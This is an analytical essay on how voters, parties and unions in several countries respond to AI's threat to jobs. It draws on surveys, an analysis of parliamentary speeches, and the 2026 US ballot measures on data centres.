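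Job losses are an even worse guide to how people feel about AI. British firms exposed to AI have made only small cuts in junior positions, yet Britons are among the more nervous respondents in the survey. In the Asia-Pacific region, demand for exposed workers has fallen, but people are more often excited.

Trust in government fits the pattern better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that South-East Asians are the most optimistic about AI and also trust their own governments most to regulate it. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that people were more concerned than excited overall, and that more of them trusted their own country to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Trust in government may make people less worried about AI, but people who are generally optimistic are also likely to trust both their government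 and AI.

*Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI*, an opinion column in The National Memo, argues that Americans worry more because they have a thin safety net and weak regulation. That is plausible for the United States, but Britons are nervous too, despite having public health care and stronger protection against dismissal.

*Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that excitement about AI also seemed to go with a good economic outlook in Ipsos's previous survey. People whose incomes have risen quickly may expect a new technology to raise them further. Japan is again an exception, because its economy has grown slowly for decades. Its shortage of workers may be part of the reason, since employees have less cause to fear losing their jobs to AI when their firms can't fill vacancies.

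With only 32 countries, nobody can reliably separate the effect of trust from those of growth, age or culture. Ipsos also interviews mostly online, so its samples in many poorer countries overrepresent educated city-dwellers. Their enthusiasm is more striking because they have the most exposed jobs, but the views of everyone else remain uncertain.

### What politicians say about AI and work

If voters are worried, parties could compete to protect them. So far most haven't. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, using a language model to classify them. About 1.06% of speeches in 2023 touched on AI or automation, and 18% of those dealt with work. By early 2026, the figures were 1.70% and 33.8%:

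2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19% of all speeches

2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57% of all speeches

The subject tripled in importance but still came up in only about one speech in 175. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55.2% were to promote or invest in AI, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, 20.6% to train workers, and only 2.3% to compensate people who lose out.

The radical left is the main opponent of unrestricted adoption. About nine in ten of its speeches with a clear view of AI described it as a threat to workers. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. Radical-right parties sounded like mainstream conservatives and mentioned opportunities in at least 80% of their speeches with a clear view, even though these parties have attracted workers threatened by robots.

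The radical right can still gain from AI by talking about immigration to win the votes of displaced clerks, as it did with factory workers. But voters who want AI itself restricted will mostly find that position on the left. Parties in government are also more enthusiastic about AI than parties in opposition, so some of today's supporters of adoption may become less enthusiastic when they lose office.

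### The United States: electricity bills and jobs

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 47 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures, but the outcome was equally one-sided (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026).

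| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on planning procedure | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

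The procedural measures did not mention data centres. The industry's only win was on one of these measures in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. People also object more to data centres built near them. In a New Jersey poll, voters were evenly split on data centres nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town.

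#### Were voters angry about jobs?

The available polling suggests that opposition to data centres is mostly not about AI itself. When the pollster TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for this poll and would benefit if voters were angrier about bills than about AI, but other reporting supports the same conclusion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and a campaign that Black environmental organisers have fought for years. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about land use and local control.

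Tax breaks for data centres were also a grievance in Texas. The state's sales tax exemption for them is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to research cited by Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

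The location of the votes is also evidence against job fears as the main cause. Ohio villages and rural townships held many of them, whereas the jobs most exposed to AI are in places such as Manhattan and San Francisco. Opposition also crossed party lines, with 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in a CBS exit poll opposing a data centre in their community.

Poll estimates of how much the issue affected the elections for Congress depend on how the question was asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor, but because the question combined the two, the result can't separate fear for jobs from anger about bills. In TrueDot's poll, 3% named data centres as their most important issue. TrueDot also asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". When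 it first asked the other half whether they had been influenced at all, the share fell to 33%.

Lundry concludes that data centres were the part of the cost-of-living problem that voters could see and vote against. He is probably right about the local measures. But voters who feared for their jobs had no measure about jobs to vote on, and some politicians connect data centres with job losses. According to Chueri and Törnberg, Senator Bernie Sanders warned in a 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new data centres.

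Opposition to data centres can slow AI without protecting any particular worker. An Ohio township that blocks one may lower its residents' bills, but a local accounts department can still use a model running in another state or country.

Organised workers can resist AI more directly. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023, mainly over pay, and won limits on how studios use AI, even though chatbots had written few scripts in their place by then. Most American office workers have no union that could negotiate similar limits.

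### China: concern without elections

The Chinese government has strong reasons to prevent a backlash. Since 2018, the leadership has put employment first on its list of six things to keep stable. In its 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy, the State Council tells officials to assess the risks to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. Courts have also ruled against several employers who replaced workers with AI.

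The plan nevertheless promotes rapid adoption of AI, even as the government tries to soften its effects. Graduates are the most likely to test this approach, since job postings have fallen most for educated beginners.

China has no competitive elections and no legal unions outside the official federation. Workers can take a dispute to arbitration, complain online or stop work without a union, but they can't vote for a party that promises to restrict AI. A lack of visible protest is therefore weak evidence that people are content. Official concern may be a better sign of how the leadership sees the risk, but it doesn't show how worried workers are.

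### South Korea and India: strong and weak unions

In January 2026, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai Motor announced plans to use humanoid robots at its American plant from 2028. Its union in South Korea soon responded that no such robot would be allowed into the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. The union represents well-paid factory workers with a long history of strikes, so management has to take the threat seriously. A temporary office worker in Seoul who fears being replaced by a language model has much less bargaining power.

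In India, unions have protested job cuts after companies announced them. In 2025, IT workers' unions demonstrated against layoffs at Tata Consultancy Services, which the company attributed to mismatched skills rather than AI. These unions represent only a small part of the industry, and the five largest firms have since resumed hiring.

Indian IT workers are a small share of the country's voters. If foreign clients replaced many of them with AI, the political effect might be slight in a national election but could be considerable in Bengaluru or Hyderabad. The Indian government would find it hard to respond, since it can't regulate how an American bank handles customer calls.

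### Germany: worried voters, optimistic politicians

Germany's parliament strongly tends to describe AI as an opportunity, while Italy's is among the more worried. Yet Battiston and colleagues found similar public opinion in the two countries, where most people expect job losses and want politicians to act. The difference between the parliaments therefore seems to come more from the parties than from the voters.

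In Germany, Green and left-wing members of parliament have concentrated on how employers use AI, pressing for workers to have a right to information, an explanation and human oversight when software makes decisions about them. Such rules can limit surveillance and unfair dismissals, but a firm that uses AI may still need fewer clerks.

German workers can also take complaints to a works council, which can bargain over new software and retraining before a dispute reaches national politics. This may be one reason AI has caused little open conflict in Germany, though there has also been little job loss to protest so far.

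### Can backlash come before job losses?

Fear can affect more votes than job loss, because far more people feel it. Suppose 1% of voters have lost their jobs to AI, and this makes them 20 percentage points more likely to support a protest party. The party gains 0.2 points. If another 40% of voters are afraid, and fear makes them one point more likely to support the party, it gains a further 0.4 points.

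The experiments in Britain and the United States support the first half of this argument, since merely reading about job losses reduced trust in democracy. The Korean car workers and the American screenwriters also acted on what they expected. Both groups had a strong union and an identifiable employer to bargain with.

Most people who fear AI do little about it, which supports the view that backlash depends on visible losses. Only 3% of Battiston and colleagues' participants signed a petition, and parliaments hardly discuss compensation. Robots shifted votes after they had damaged factory jobs. Haslberger and his co-authors ran their British experiment in mid-2023, when few workplaces had adopted generative AI. The University of St. Gallen reports that the team plans to study whether people will demand more protection for themselves once it is clearer who wins and who loses.

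Hiring freezes are also hard to protest against, because no one is dismissed and the people who would have been hired as trainees don't know one another. These people may still vote against the government because they can't find a good job, in which case a study of attitudes to AI would miss the connection.

The American data-centre votes suggest that people need something visible to oppose, but a building site and a higher electricity bill can be enough without any lost jobs. A country could therefore see a backlash against AI while its employment figures still look healthy, particularly if it builds many data centres near people's homes. A backlash over jobs would more likely begin when a large, well-known employer openly replaces its staff with AI, because workers would know whom to blame and journalists would have something to report.
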